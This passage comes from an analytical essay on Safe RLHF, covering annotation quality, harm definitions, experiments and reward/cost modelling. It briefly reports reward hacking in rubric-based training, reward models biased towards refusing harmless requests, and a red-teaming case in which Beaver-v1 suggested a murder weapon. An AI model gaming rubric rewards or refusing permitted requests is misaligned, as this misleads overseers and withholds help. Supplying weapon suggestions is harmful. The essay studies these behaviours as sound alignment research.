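They also began giving their 28 annotators labels and written analyses suggested by GPT-4, because earlier experience had convinced them that people remain inconsistent even after extensive training. GPT-4 also did the first quality inspection, on 20 per cent of the data, before human checkers and then researchers inspected smaller samples.

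With this help, annotators agreed with researchers 83.8 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 82.3 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret as evidence of accuracy, because two annotators who accept the same mistaken suggestion agree with each other, and a check by GPT-4 is unlikely to catch a mistake that GPT-4 introduced.

PKU-SafeRLHF pairs separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness with overall preferences, so it could support a better test of asking separately than the one in Safe RLHF. Researchers could compare agreement on the two kinds of question and count how often the overall choice is the more helpful response when the other response is more harmless. However, the published agreement table gives only one figure for each pair of groups and doesn't distinguish between the questions.

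### Errors in the labels

Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited public datasets used to train harmless language models, including Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data and data from the Peking University group. They found label errors in an average of 6.16 per cent of cases. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier audit that found an average of 3.4 per cent in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including the image collection ImageNet and a set of Amazon reviews. In that audit, correcting the errors changed which models scored higher. The two audits used different methods, so the gap is only a rough indication that harm is harder to label.

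BeaverTails' agreement figure of 81.68 per cent also gives an estimate of how often an annotator is wrong. Suppose that every response has a correct safety label and that annotators make mistakes independently, each with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Setting this to 81.68 per cent gives an $e$ of about 10 per cent. On the same assumptions, a majority vote among three annotators would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

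Voting and audits assume that annotators make mistakes independently and that each label has a correct answer. These assumptions are weakest in the cases that matter most. Annotators who share a misunderstanding will make the same mistake, and voting won't remove it. Some disputed labels may also have no correct answer, in which case an error found in an audit only shows that the auditor agrees with one group of annotators over another. The cost model learns from these labels and makes further mistakes of its own.

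### Who decides what counts as harm

The annotation guides contain many judgements that people in other countries might reject. The BeaverTails guide puts encouraging users to take part in demonstrations in the same category as arson and incitement to crime. PKU-SafeRLHF lists an organised, unauthorised, medium-sized protest as an example of moderate harm, and privately discussing "reactionary topics" as a minor threat to national security. An annotator who regards protest as an ordinary political right could read the same responses just as carefully and label them safe.

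Ji and colleagues acknowledge that BeaverTails' annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that this may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. Their selection test narrowed it further, because requiring candidates to match the researchers' answers removes careful annotators who disagree as well as careless ones. Part of the measured agreement is therefore due to who was allowed to take part, regardless of whether they were asked about helpfulness and harm separately.

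This problem also occurs outside the Peking University data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, found quality issues and failures in how the dataset conceptualises harm. In its experiments, models trained on the data behaved differently on safety across demographic groups, and the audit calls for preference datasets with a better demographic balance. Asking about harm separately would make disagreements between groups easier to find, because the answers would no longer also reflect differing views of helpfulness. But if developers merge the answers into one label per response, they lose this advantage, and the cost model learns the majority's view of harm.

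### Judging harm apart from helpfulness

The case for treating helpfulness and harm as separate is strongest for judgments of helpfulness. A chemist, for example, can tell whether a synthesis route would work without approving of the product. In BeaverTails, the scores of a reward model trained on the helpfulness rankings had no significant correlation with the safety labels, which Ji and colleagues present as a sign that the two qualities are distinct. But the lack of correlation could also mean that annotators let harm influence their helpfulness rankings. Most of the prompts came from red-teaming, where annotators who ignored harm should often have preferred the response that complied, so unsafe responses might have been expected to score higher.

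An example from PKU-SafeRLHF shows how concern about harm can enter the helpfulness ranking. A user whose company is being sued by the government asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A suggests paying through an intermediary, while Response B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The dataset records B as both safer and more helpful. If helpfulness meant only doing what the user asked, A should have ranked higher. Perhaps the annotator thought that a lawyer would serve the user's real aim of settling the lawsuit. That is a sensible reading of "helpful", but it takes the consequences of the advice into account.

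Harm is harder to isolate because the facts that make an answer useful can also make it dangerous. In the PKU-SafeRLHF guide, Ji and colleagues give the example of bomb-making instructions, which become less safe as they become more accurate and complete. For such a request, the harm ranking reverses the helpfulness ranking and so adds little information, and most people would refuse anyway. The painkiller question is harder because the annotator can't tell whether a worried parent is asking. Taken literally, the requirement of no risk in any category makes a full answer unsafe, along with much ordinary medical advice. An annotator who labels the full answer safe has probably decided that the benefit to most readers justifies the risk to a few. Under the guide, annotators should consider later consequences but avoid "excessive extrapolation", so they have to decide for themselves where to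 stop.

A defender of separation could answer that annotators can estimate a risk without weighing it against a benefit. They could judge how likely the dosage information is to contribute to an injury, and how serious the injury would be, without considering the parent. Severity levels partly do this, but they cover only the size of the harm, not its probability. This reply works for rankings and estimates of harm, but not for the yes-or-no label, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before calling a response safe. A developer who sets the cost threshold at zero therefore adopts the annotators' view of acceptable risk, including any allowance they made for the usefulness of the answer.

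## Are models trained on separate signals safer and more helpful?

In 2023, human evaluators and GPT-4 both judged that Safe RLHF had made a small language model much safer and more helpful. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from using separate signals for helpfulness and harm, because the researchers also collected extra labels, repeated the process three times and searched for prompts that the model handled badly.

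### The Beaver results

Dai and colleagues call the models from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Annotators labelled each model's responses to a set of evaluation prompts as safe or unsafe. They found 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's.

Human evaluators and GPT-4 also compared responses from two models to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. By the usual convention, a model rated $D$ points above another should win this share of comparisons:

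$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A gap of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a gap of 400 points about 91 per cent.

| Quality | Judge | Beaver-v3's Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Humans | 363.86 | 89% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | 237.98 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |

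The implied win rates are estimates, because each Elo score summarises comparisons among all four models. Dai and colleagues describe the human and GPT-4 ratings as almost consistent, and both sets favour Beaver-v3 on helpfulness and harmlessness. But the human ratings show a larger gain in helpfulness than in harmlessness, while GPT-4's ratings show the reverse.

An 80 per cent win rate for harmlessness is consistent with harmful responses having almost disappeared, because nearly half of Alpaca-7B's responses were already safe. If Beaver-v3 won every comparison in which Alpaca-7B gave a harmful response, it would need to win only about 57 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall.

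In one red-teaming example from Dai and colleagues, a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon. Beaver-v1 said twice that it could not answer, but in between it suggested a concealed knife or a gun. Beaver-v3 declined and directed the user to the police and a crisis centre. It gave a poor reason for declining, that possessing a weapon used in a crime is illegal, but its response contained nothing dangerous.

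### What the later rounds added

The training data gives a rough record of progress, because each round's model wrote the responses that annotators judged in the next. The published counts of safe and unsafe pairs imply that about 51 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses were unsafe, compared with 30 per cent for Beaver-v1 and 11 per cent for Beaver-v2. These figures count a response once for every pair it appears in, and the researchers changed the mix of prompts between rounds. Even so, they suggest that the model still gave many unsafe responses after one round of Safe RLHF, and that much of the final improvement came in later rounds.

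Several things changed after the first round. Annotators judged fresh responses, so the new reward and cost models learned from the kind of text the current policy produced. The researchers added prompts from their own attacks, which made up about 9 per cent of the prompts in the second round and 11 per cent in the third. They also tightened the cost threshold, which should reduce harm even with the same data. They replaced the reference model with the previous round's policy, so the KL penalty no longer held the new policy close to Alpaca-7B.

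Dai and colleagues credit red-teaming with making the later models more harmless. That is plausible, but they did not run a second round without the new prompts. They also did not train a model in one round on the data from all three, so their results can't show whether three rounds work better than one round with three times as much annotation. They explain that they needed the intermediate models as targets for red-teaming. Developers could also use repeated annotation and red-teaming with single-preference training, so the fall from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent does not measure the benefit of separation.

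### The single-preference ablation

To test the value of separation, Dai and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. They fine-tuned a model with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences that annotators had given for first-round responses. The model became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. They plot the win rates but don't give the numbers.

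Red-teaming and repeated rounds can't explain this difference, because both versions used only the first round's responses. But unlike the single-preference version, Safe RLHF used separate questions, more labels, two scoring networks instead of one, and a limit on the average cost.

The extra labels could account for much of the gap. In about 85 per cent of first-round pairs, the two responses were both safe or both unsafe. If annotators giving an overall preference chose the better-written response in these pairs, only the remaining 15 per cent would train the reward model to score safe responses above unsafe ones. The 44 per cent of pairs with two unsafe responses might even train it to score the more competent harmful answer higher. Safe RLHF's harm comparisons and safety labels avoid this problem. If this explanation is right, adding safety labels to single-preference data might recover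 some of the lost harmlessness without a full set of separate comparisons.

Annotation errors may also have contributed, since the researchers approved less than 80 per cent of the sampled overall preferences. Suppose annotators should prefer one response 95 per cent of the time, but one in five of their labels is reversed at random. The observed preference falls to 77 per cent, and the score difference the reward model learns shrinks from about 2.9 to 1.2. With the same KL penalty, a smaller difference changes the policy less. But random errors should weaken both helpfulness and harmlessness, and this model still became notably more helpful. Errors could explain the result better if they were concentrated in pairs where helpfulness and harm conflict, which would support asking annotators about each separately.

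The single-preference model may also have gained less harmlessness in exchange for more helpfulness, which would make its balance different rather than worse. That balance depended on how annotators weighed harm, and the researchers did not test other annotator instructions. Dai and colleagues reasonably count the adjustable balance of Safe RLHF as an advantage. To show that separation also improves the trade-off itself, researchers would need to train several single-preference models with different instructions about harm and compare them with Safe RLHF at equal levels of helpfulness.

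### When separation is not enough

In one variant, Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost. This variant kept helpfulness and harm separate but improved harmlessness much less than the full method, so a separate safety score was not enough to produce the full method's improvement.

Fixed weighting also did less well than Safe RLHF in the researchers' tests. Comparing it with the single-preference model would be useful because neither method limits the average cost, so any difference between them would have to come from the questions, the labels or the number of networks. The researchers plot the fixed-weighting curve on the same graph as the single-preference result, but in the text they compare each method only with Safe RLHF.

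| Safe RLHF compared with | What differs | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, after three rounds | The whole procedure | Harmful responses fall from 53.08% to 2.45% |
| Single-preference training | Questions, labels, number of networks and cost limit | Safe RLHF improves harmlessness more |
| Safety classifier as cost | How the harm score is trained | Safe RLHF improves harmlessness more |
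| Fixed weighting | Whether the weight on cost adapts | Safe RLHF balances the two qualities better |

Tanwar and Atanasova's results are also relevant to how many networks to use, since their mixed reward models often ranked responses less well than their specialised ones. But Tanwar and Atanasova did not use any of these models to fine-tune a policy.

### How much the evaluation can show

Dai and colleagues built their own evaluation set because they knew of no existing one that covered both safety and helpfulness. It combined prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that they had excluded from training, and 10 per cent of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts favour the later Beaver models, because the researchers had looked for prompts that defeated an earlier one and had trained its successors on other prompts from the same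 attacks. Good results on the held-out prompts show that the later models could resist similar attacks, but not that they could resist unfamiliar ones.

The emphasis on harmful requests also limits what the helpfulness scores mean. When a user asks for help with a crime, a "more helpful" response may be a refusal that explains the law and suggests where to get support. A model that improves at this hasn't necessarily improved at writing code or summarising a document. The researchers also tested only single-turn conversations, in which a user can't follow up on a refusal.

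Human annotators can judge most directly whether the training worked as intended, but their labels are not fully independent evidence, because the annotators judged the final responses against the same harm categories that shaped the cost model's training data. The 2.45 per cent figure therefore shows how well Beaver-v3 learned one group's definition of harm.

GPT-4 was the only judge in the ablations, and its instructions for scoring harmlessness also rewarded helpfulness. Dai and colleagues told it to give a higher score to a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information". A response that was already safe had to offer more helpful information to score higher. This resembles the annotation guide, which ranks a bare refusal below one with useful guidance, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A model could raise its harmlessness score by writing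 fuller refusals without giving fewer dangerous answers.

The weakest evidence comes from another pair of reward and cost models, which Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds and used to score the Beaver models' responses. By these scores, the responses first moved towards lower cost and then, in the third round, towards higher reward. But the scoring models learned from the same annotations as the models that guided the fine-tuning. If both pairs wrongly rate a certain kind of harmful response as safe, the policy can learn to produce it and the evaluation won't detect it. The human and GPT-4 comparisons help check for this problem.

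Finally, Alpaca-7B was an unusually easy model to improve. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. That mix made changes in safety easy to see, but a model that already refuses most dangerous requests has much less room for improvement. They also suggested that starting from Llama 2, a newer model, might give better results.

### Comparisons on newer models

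*PKU-SafeRLHF* compares the two approaches on three starting models. Alpaca1 is the model used for Safe RLHF, while Alpaca2 and Alpaca3 are built on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Ji and colleagues trained one version of each model with ordinary PPO on single preferences and another with Safe RLHF on separate preferences, then measured how often each version beat its starting model.

The last column below applies the Bradley–Terry model to their results to estimate how often the Safe RLHF version would beat the single-preference version in a direct comparison.

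| Starting model | Quality | Single-preference win rate | Safe RLHF win rate | Estimated direct win rate for Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 61% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 51% |
| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 56% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 67% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 60% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 65% |

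Safe RLHF does better in all six comparisons, which makes this the broadest evidence in its favour. But the advantage is modest, and it almost disappears for harmlessness on Alpaca1. The paper does not name the judge for these results. It lists only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so differences of a few points could be partly due to chance.

Ji and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the earlier Safe RLHF experiment. The direction is the same, but single-preference training did much better on harmlessness this time. The annotation procedure may partly explain this. Annotators could see the safety labels and GPT-4's analysis when they compared responses, and they gave their overall preferences in the same stage, so they had already considered harm separately before making the overall choice. The single-preference models may therefore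 have benefited from some of the separation that the experiment was meant to test.

The compared methods also differ in both their annotations and their training algorithms. Most of the listed settings, including the KL penalty, are the same, but only Safe RLHF has a cost model and an adjustable multiplier. Ji and colleagues credit the improvement to both the separate preferences and the Lagrangian method, but we can't tell from their experiment how much each contributed.

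The choice of dataset sometimes mattered more than separating the preferences. For all three starting models, Safe RLHF with the older BeaverTails data produced lower win rates for both helpfulness and harmlessness than single-preference training on PKU-SafeRLHF. The largest gap was in harmlessness on Alpaca2, where the win rates were 63.8 per cent with Safe RLHF and 88.6 per cent with single-preference training.

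Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), a group outside Peking University, also found that Safe RLHF improves a newer model. They used it as a baseline for their own method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B to follow instructions with the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned it on the Peking group's separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the Safe RLHF model more helpful than its starting model 76 per cent of the time, and the starting model more helpful 16 per cent of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 77 and 6 per cent. The rest were ties. With only 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about eight points.

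This supports the claim that training on separate signals can improve both qualities, but it does not test whether a single preference would have worked as well. Chittepu and colleagues also departed from the original method by training the cost model on harm comparisons without the safety-label terms that set its zero point. Their own method, which also uses separate scores but sets a more cautious limit on cost, beat Safe RLHF in 55 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and lost in 30 per cent. For harmlessness, it won 46 per cent and lost 29 per cent. How developers use the two scores can therefore affect the results even when the underlying preferences are the same.

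None of these experiments isolates the effect of separation. The PKU-SafeRLHF data would allow a more careful test using four models. Researchers could train the first on the annotators' overall preferences, and the second on preferences produced by a fixed rule that combines their separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They could train the third with separate reward and cost models at a fixed weighting, and the fourth with Safe RLHF. Comparing each model with the previous one would show the effects of changing the annotations, using separate networks and adding the constraint, in that order.

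## What do separate scores show about the trade-off?

With a reward model and a cost model, a developer can plot each response as a point, with cost on one axis and reward on the other. In the earlier example with three responses, the harmful answer lies at cost 4 and reward 2, and the refusal at cost −3 and reward −1. A policy's responses form a cloud of points, which shifts as training changes the policy.

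### Responses as points

Dai and colleagues plotted the reward and cost of responses from Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models to the same prompts, using scoring models trained on data from all three rounds. Alpaca-7B's points fall almost evenly on either side of zero cost. The first round shifts the points towards lower cost, and the second leaves fewer on the unsafe side. In the third round, the points move towards higher reward and most stay on the safe side, which suggests that the model's answers improved without becoming less safe.

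The plots show a shift in the whole cloud of points more reliably than they show how often rare failures occur. On test data, this cost model disagreed with the annotators' safety labels about 14 per cent of the time. With an error rate that high, the plots would not distinguish a model that gives harmful responses 2 per cent of the time from one that does so 5 per cent of the time.

A single overall score can hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose a developer in the three-response example tracks only the average reward minus the average cost. When λ rises from 1 to 2, this figure increases only from 1.96 to 2.00, while the share of refusals rises from about 50 to 88 per cent. The separate averages show that reward falls by 0.78 and cost by 0.82. If reward had fallen while cost stayed the same, the model would have become worse at answering without becoming any more cautious.

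Averages can't show whether the added caution was useful, but a developer can check by comparing the old and new responses to each prompt. If a refusal replaced a response with a cost well below zero, the model gave up a useful answer that the cost model had already rated safe.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The researchers checked responses for harm with a safety classifier and separately rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. More than 97.5 per cent of responses passed the safety check, but on prompts chosen to test safety, over 30 per cent received the lowest helpfulness score, which the safety results alone would not have shown. Sampling up to 64 responses per prompt did not raise the best helpfulness scores.

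### λ as a price

The multiplier λ shows how much the cost limit holds back the rest of the objective. Let $V(\tau)$ be the best value that any policy can reach when its average cost must not exceed the threshold τ:

$$V(\tau) = \max_{\pi}\big[\text{average reward} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average cost} \le \tau$$

If $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at the optimum, then

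$$\frac{dV}{d\tau} = \lambda^*$$

To see why, write the objective with the constraint included:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda\,(\text{average cost} - \tau)$$

Raising τ by a small amount adds λ times that amount to the value. The best policy and the best λ also change, but because both were already at their optimum, small adjustments to them have almost no effect on the value. Chittepu and colleagues call the optimal λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", using the economists' term for the gain from relaxing a limit by one unit.

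In the three-response example, λ is about 0.36 when the threshold is 0. Raising the threshold to 0.1 increases $V$ by about 0.035, close to the estimate of 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036. About 0.032 of the gain is extra reward, and the rest comes from a smaller KL penalty. λ is therefore the rate at which reward minus the KL penalty, rather than reward alone, increases with the threshold.

The price rises as the limit becomes stricter:

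| Cost threshold | λ at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2.46 or higher | 0 |
| 0 | 0.36 |
| −1.95 | 1 |
| −2.76 | 2 |

The rate at which reward rises with permitted cost is zero when the policy would meet the limit anyway. At a threshold of −2.76, where the model refuses 88 per cent of the time, permitting slightly more cost would gain a lot of reward. But each rate applies only near its own threshold. Relaxing the limit from −1.95 to 0 gains 1.15 in reward, less than the 1.95 implied by the starting rate of 1, because the rate falls as the limit is relaxed.

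### What the units mean

Rewards on different prompts are hard to compare, because adding any constant $b(x)$ to all the reward model's scores for a prompt $x$ would fit the annotators' comparisons equally well. A response that scores 5 on a cooking question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a tax question, and part of the cloud's spread along the reward axis is arbitrary. The cloud's movement from one model to another is more meaningful, because $b(x)$ cancels when a developer compares two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model. Dai and colleagues' plots of the four models meet both conditions.

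From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of each score when they trained the reward and cost models. The comparisons don't determine $b(x)$, so even a weak penalty can fix its value. Rewards of 102 and 101 fit a comparison as well as 0.5 and −0.5, but their penalty is far larger. The penalty therefore pushes the rewards for each prompt towards an average of zero. Rewards still aren't comparable across prompts, because excellent responses to one prompt and poor responses to another would both average about zero.

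Costs are easier to compare across prompts than rewards, because the safety labels give every prompt the same zero. But a cost reflects how likely an annotator is to call a response unsafe, not how much damage the response could do. A mild insult that every annotator labels unsafe can therefore get a higher cost than risky medical advice that they disagree about.

The size of λ depends on the scale of the costs. If a developer doubles every cost in the example and keeps the threshold at zero, the optimal λ halves to 0.18. The policy stays the same because λ multiplied by cost hasn't changed. If the threshold weren't zero, the developer would have to double it too.

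Even when the units stay the same, λ depends on which responses the model can give. Suppose the safe partial answer improves and its reward rises from 1 to 2. At a threshold of 0, λ then falls from 0.36 to 0.23 because the model gives up less reward by answering safely, although nobody's view of harm has changed. Since λ depends on both the units and the available responses, a λ of 2 doesn't mean that the developer considers a unit of harm twice as bad as a unit of help is good. A developer also can't directly compare values of λ from the three rounds of Safe RLHF, since each round used new reward and cost models.

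Score scales vary widely in practice. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The average score gap between the better and worse response was 4.5 to 9.4 points in Skywork, depending on the quality tested, and 0.02 to 0.10 points in ArmoRM.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that their scores for one response about who created Superman varied widely. They treat this variation as a sign that reward models are unreliable. Some of it may be harmless, though, because two models can score the same response differently and still agree on how it compares with every alternative.

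### What the scores leave unexplained

Separate scores make one step of the process fully transparent, because anyone with the reward, the cost and λ can calculate the combined score and see how much each part contributed. Language models that act as judges don't guarantee this transparency, even when they score each criterion before giving an overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which a judge's criterion scores could explain between 10 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-32B) and 74 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in its overall verdicts.

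The reward and cost models themselves remain opaque. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of contributions from its internal components, but the components that contribute most may not be the ones that affect the score most. Nadaf tested this by running a model on the preferred response while replacing one component's internal values with those from the worse response. Components with larger contributions did not tend to change the score more when their values were replaced. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layers contributed most but replacing their values had almost no effect, while replacing those in part of the first layer changed the score by about 30 points. Nadaf tested only three pairs of responses per model, so the correlations are rough, but they are a reason for caution about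 using a breakdown of the score to explain it.

Safe RLHF's single cost also merges all 14 categories of harm. A cost of 3 could come from a privacy violation or from instructions for making a weapon, and two policies with the same average cost could cause quite different harms. *ENCORE* (2025) uses safety reward models with a separate output for each attribute or rule. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives each constrained objective its own multiplier. With separate outputs and multipliers, a developer could set one limit for privacy and another for weapons, and see how much reward would be lost by tightening each limit slightly. Comparing those losses would require the two costs to have comparable units.

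Neither score shows why the policy wrote a particular response. If a refusal gets a low cost score, the policy might have judged the danger accurately or merely reacted to one alarming word.

### Do the scores measure what they are named after?

The names "helpfulness" and "harm" describe the questions annotators answered, but a model trained on their answers may learn something else. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this directly on small reward models. In XSTest, each pair contains a refusal and an answer, and the refusal is the right choice only for dangerous requests. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the refusal, calculated from their accuracy figures.

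| Training data | Prefers refusal to dangerous requests | Prefers refusal to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comparisons | 98.7% | 94.2% |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% |

The helpfulness-only models almost always preferred answers, while the harm-only models were biased towards refusals. On this test, both kinds of model seem to have learned a single scale from refusing to complying, and to favour opposite ends of it. Only the models trained on both kinds of comparison clearly distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones.

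This counts against separate models, but it doesn't show that combining their scores would fail. The percentages reflect only which response scored higher, not by how much. If the harm-only model favours refusals by a wide margin on dangerous requests but a narrow one on harmless requests, subtracting its cost from the reward could still produce the right choice. The Anthropic data also lacks Safe RLHF's safety labels and its rule that a bare refusal ranks below a more informative safe response. A cost model trained with both might depend less on refusals, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not test one.

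The helpfulness-only models also did badly at recognising the more helpful response when the worse one looked better on the surface. On four adversarial sets from LLMBar, a test of instruction-following, they chose correctly 21 to 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so they systematically favoured the misleading response. The harm-only models chose correctly 64 to 74 per cent of the time.

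Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the tenth of the models' neurons that were most active on harm comparisons. On XSTest, the harm-only models' accuracy fell by 27 percentage points where a refusal was right and rose by 27 points where an answer was right. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote harmlessness and suppress helpfulness. However, both changes moved accuracy closer to 50 per cent, as would happen if switching off the neurons had simply made the models' choices more random.

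Named qualities can also overlap rather than conflict. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that scores for separate attributes usually rise together with overall preference, because better responses tend to be more helpful, correct and coherent. Nadaf's measurements are consistent with this assumption. He represented helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity as directions inside each model and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In ArmoRM, which has separate outputs for 19 qualities, the similarities ranged from 0.341 to 0.954. Some overlap is legitimate, since a correct answer is usually more helpful. But high scores on several overlapping qualities are weaker evidence than the same scores on independent ones.

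Even when a reward or cost model agrees with most human labels, it may be relying on the surface form of responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that models that read only surface form could reproduce 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets. The reward and cost models behind Dai and colleagues' plots ranked 74 and 70 per cent of test pairs correctly, respectively. The datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't show that Dai and colleagues' models relied on surface form, but their ranking accuracy doesn't rule it out.

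Chen and colleagues propose two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the relevant quality, and should change when a small edit alters that quality. A developer could test a cost model the same way. Rewording a dangerous recipe should barely change its cost, while replacing the one ingredient that makes it dangerous should lower the cost sharply.

The problem remains when developers break helpfulness into more specific criteria. Some train models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for including something and only 8.6 per cent for leaving something out. After training, models met more of the items that reward inclusion (42.5 per cent, up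 from 27.6) but slightly fewer of those that reward omission (49.6 per cent, down from 51.6).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a sharper divergence on medical questions. Training against a rubric raised the model's coverage of the rubric by 5.5 points but lowered its score on criteria written by physicians by 28.1 points, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. With a second judge, from the same model family as the one that supplied the training reward, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2.

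## How easily can the balance be changed?

Suppose a developer finds that a trained model refuses too often. In single-preference training, the annotators' choices already reflect how much weight they gave to harm, so the developer would have to write new instructions, collect new comparisons, and retrain both the reward model and the policy. With separate reward and cost scores, the developer can keep the annotations and change only how training combines the scores.

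| What the developer changes | New human labels | New training | Extra work per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to annotators in single-preference training | All comparisons | Reward model and policy | None |
| Definition of harm behind the cost model | Safety labels and harm comparisons | Cost model and policy | None |
| Cost threshold or fixed weight | None | Policy | None |
| Weight for choosing among several sampled replies | None | None | Generating and scoring the replies |

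At the scale of Safe RLHF, retraining the policy takes less than a day, while a round of annotation takes about three weeks. A developer who disagrees with the harm labels saves less time. If they think that encouraging a demonstration is harmless, for example, raising the threshold to allow it would also permit more of everything else the cost model scores as harmful. They need new harm labels and a new cost model, though they can keep the helpfulness data and the reward model.

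### The fixed-weighting experiment

Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weight on cost during training works better than keeping it constant. For the constant version, they trained on the blended score

$$R_\nu = R - \nu C$$

with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

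The two lowest weights over-optimised helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute the difference to the multiplier λ, which falls once the model meets the cost limit and so keeps training from pushing harmlessness too far.

In the experiment, one adaptive run beat seven constant weights. In the ideal case, however, every combination of helpfulness and safety that a constraint can reach can also be reached with a constant weight.

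### Why one fixed weight should do as well

Let $F(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward minus its KL penalty, and $C(\pi)$ its average cost. Suppose $\pi_\nu$ is the best possible policy under fixed weighting with weight ν, and its average cost turns out to be τ. Because $\pi_\nu$ is the best at this weight, every other policy π satisfies

$$F(\pi) - \nu\, C(\pi) \;\le\; F(\pi_\nu) - \nu\,\tau$$

which rearranges to

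$$F(\pi) \;\le\; F(\pi_\nu) + \nu\,\big(C(\pi) - \tau\big)$$

If π also keeps its average cost at or below τ, the last term is zero or negative, so π can't beat $\pi_\nu$. The fixed-weight policy is therefore also the best policy under a cost threshold of τ.

Conversely, every threshold has a matching weight if the policy is unrestricted, the objective includes a KL penalty, and some policy can keep its cost strictly below the threshold. This follows from a result that Chittepu and colleagues proved for the multiplier, and Liu and colleagues give a similar proof. Under these assumptions, the constrained optimum is the ideal policy for a single value of λ, so fixed weighting with ν at that value has the same optimum. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* extends the argument to several cost limits, each with its own multiplier.

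In the earlier example with three possible responses, a threshold of 0 leads to a λ of about 0.36. The resulting policy gives the harmful answer 26 per cent of the time, the safe partial answer 58 per cent and the refusal 16 per cent. Fixed weighting with ν at 0.36 produces the same percentages.

### Where the advantage may have come from

One explanation is that none of the seven weights in the experiment was close to the right one. In the three-response example with β at 0.1, the average cost is close to 4 at a weight of 0.01 and close to −1 at 0.5. A weight of about 0.23 brings it to 0, and none of the seven weights would bring it near 0. An adaptive multiplier can find such a weight in one run.

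This is a practical advantage even in the ideal case. The right weight also changes with the model. With β at 1, a better safe answer lowered the right weight from 0.36 to 0.23. A developer who kept the weight at 0.36 would get an average cost of about −0.51 and give up reward that a threshold of 0 allows.

A weak KL penalty, rather than the constant weight itself, may also explain some of the over-optimisation at high fixed weights. This penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so a high λ doesn't overwhelm the penalty. The formula for fixed weighting has no such division, so if Dai and colleagues ran it as written with β at 0.1, the penalty would have had little effect at a weight of 100.

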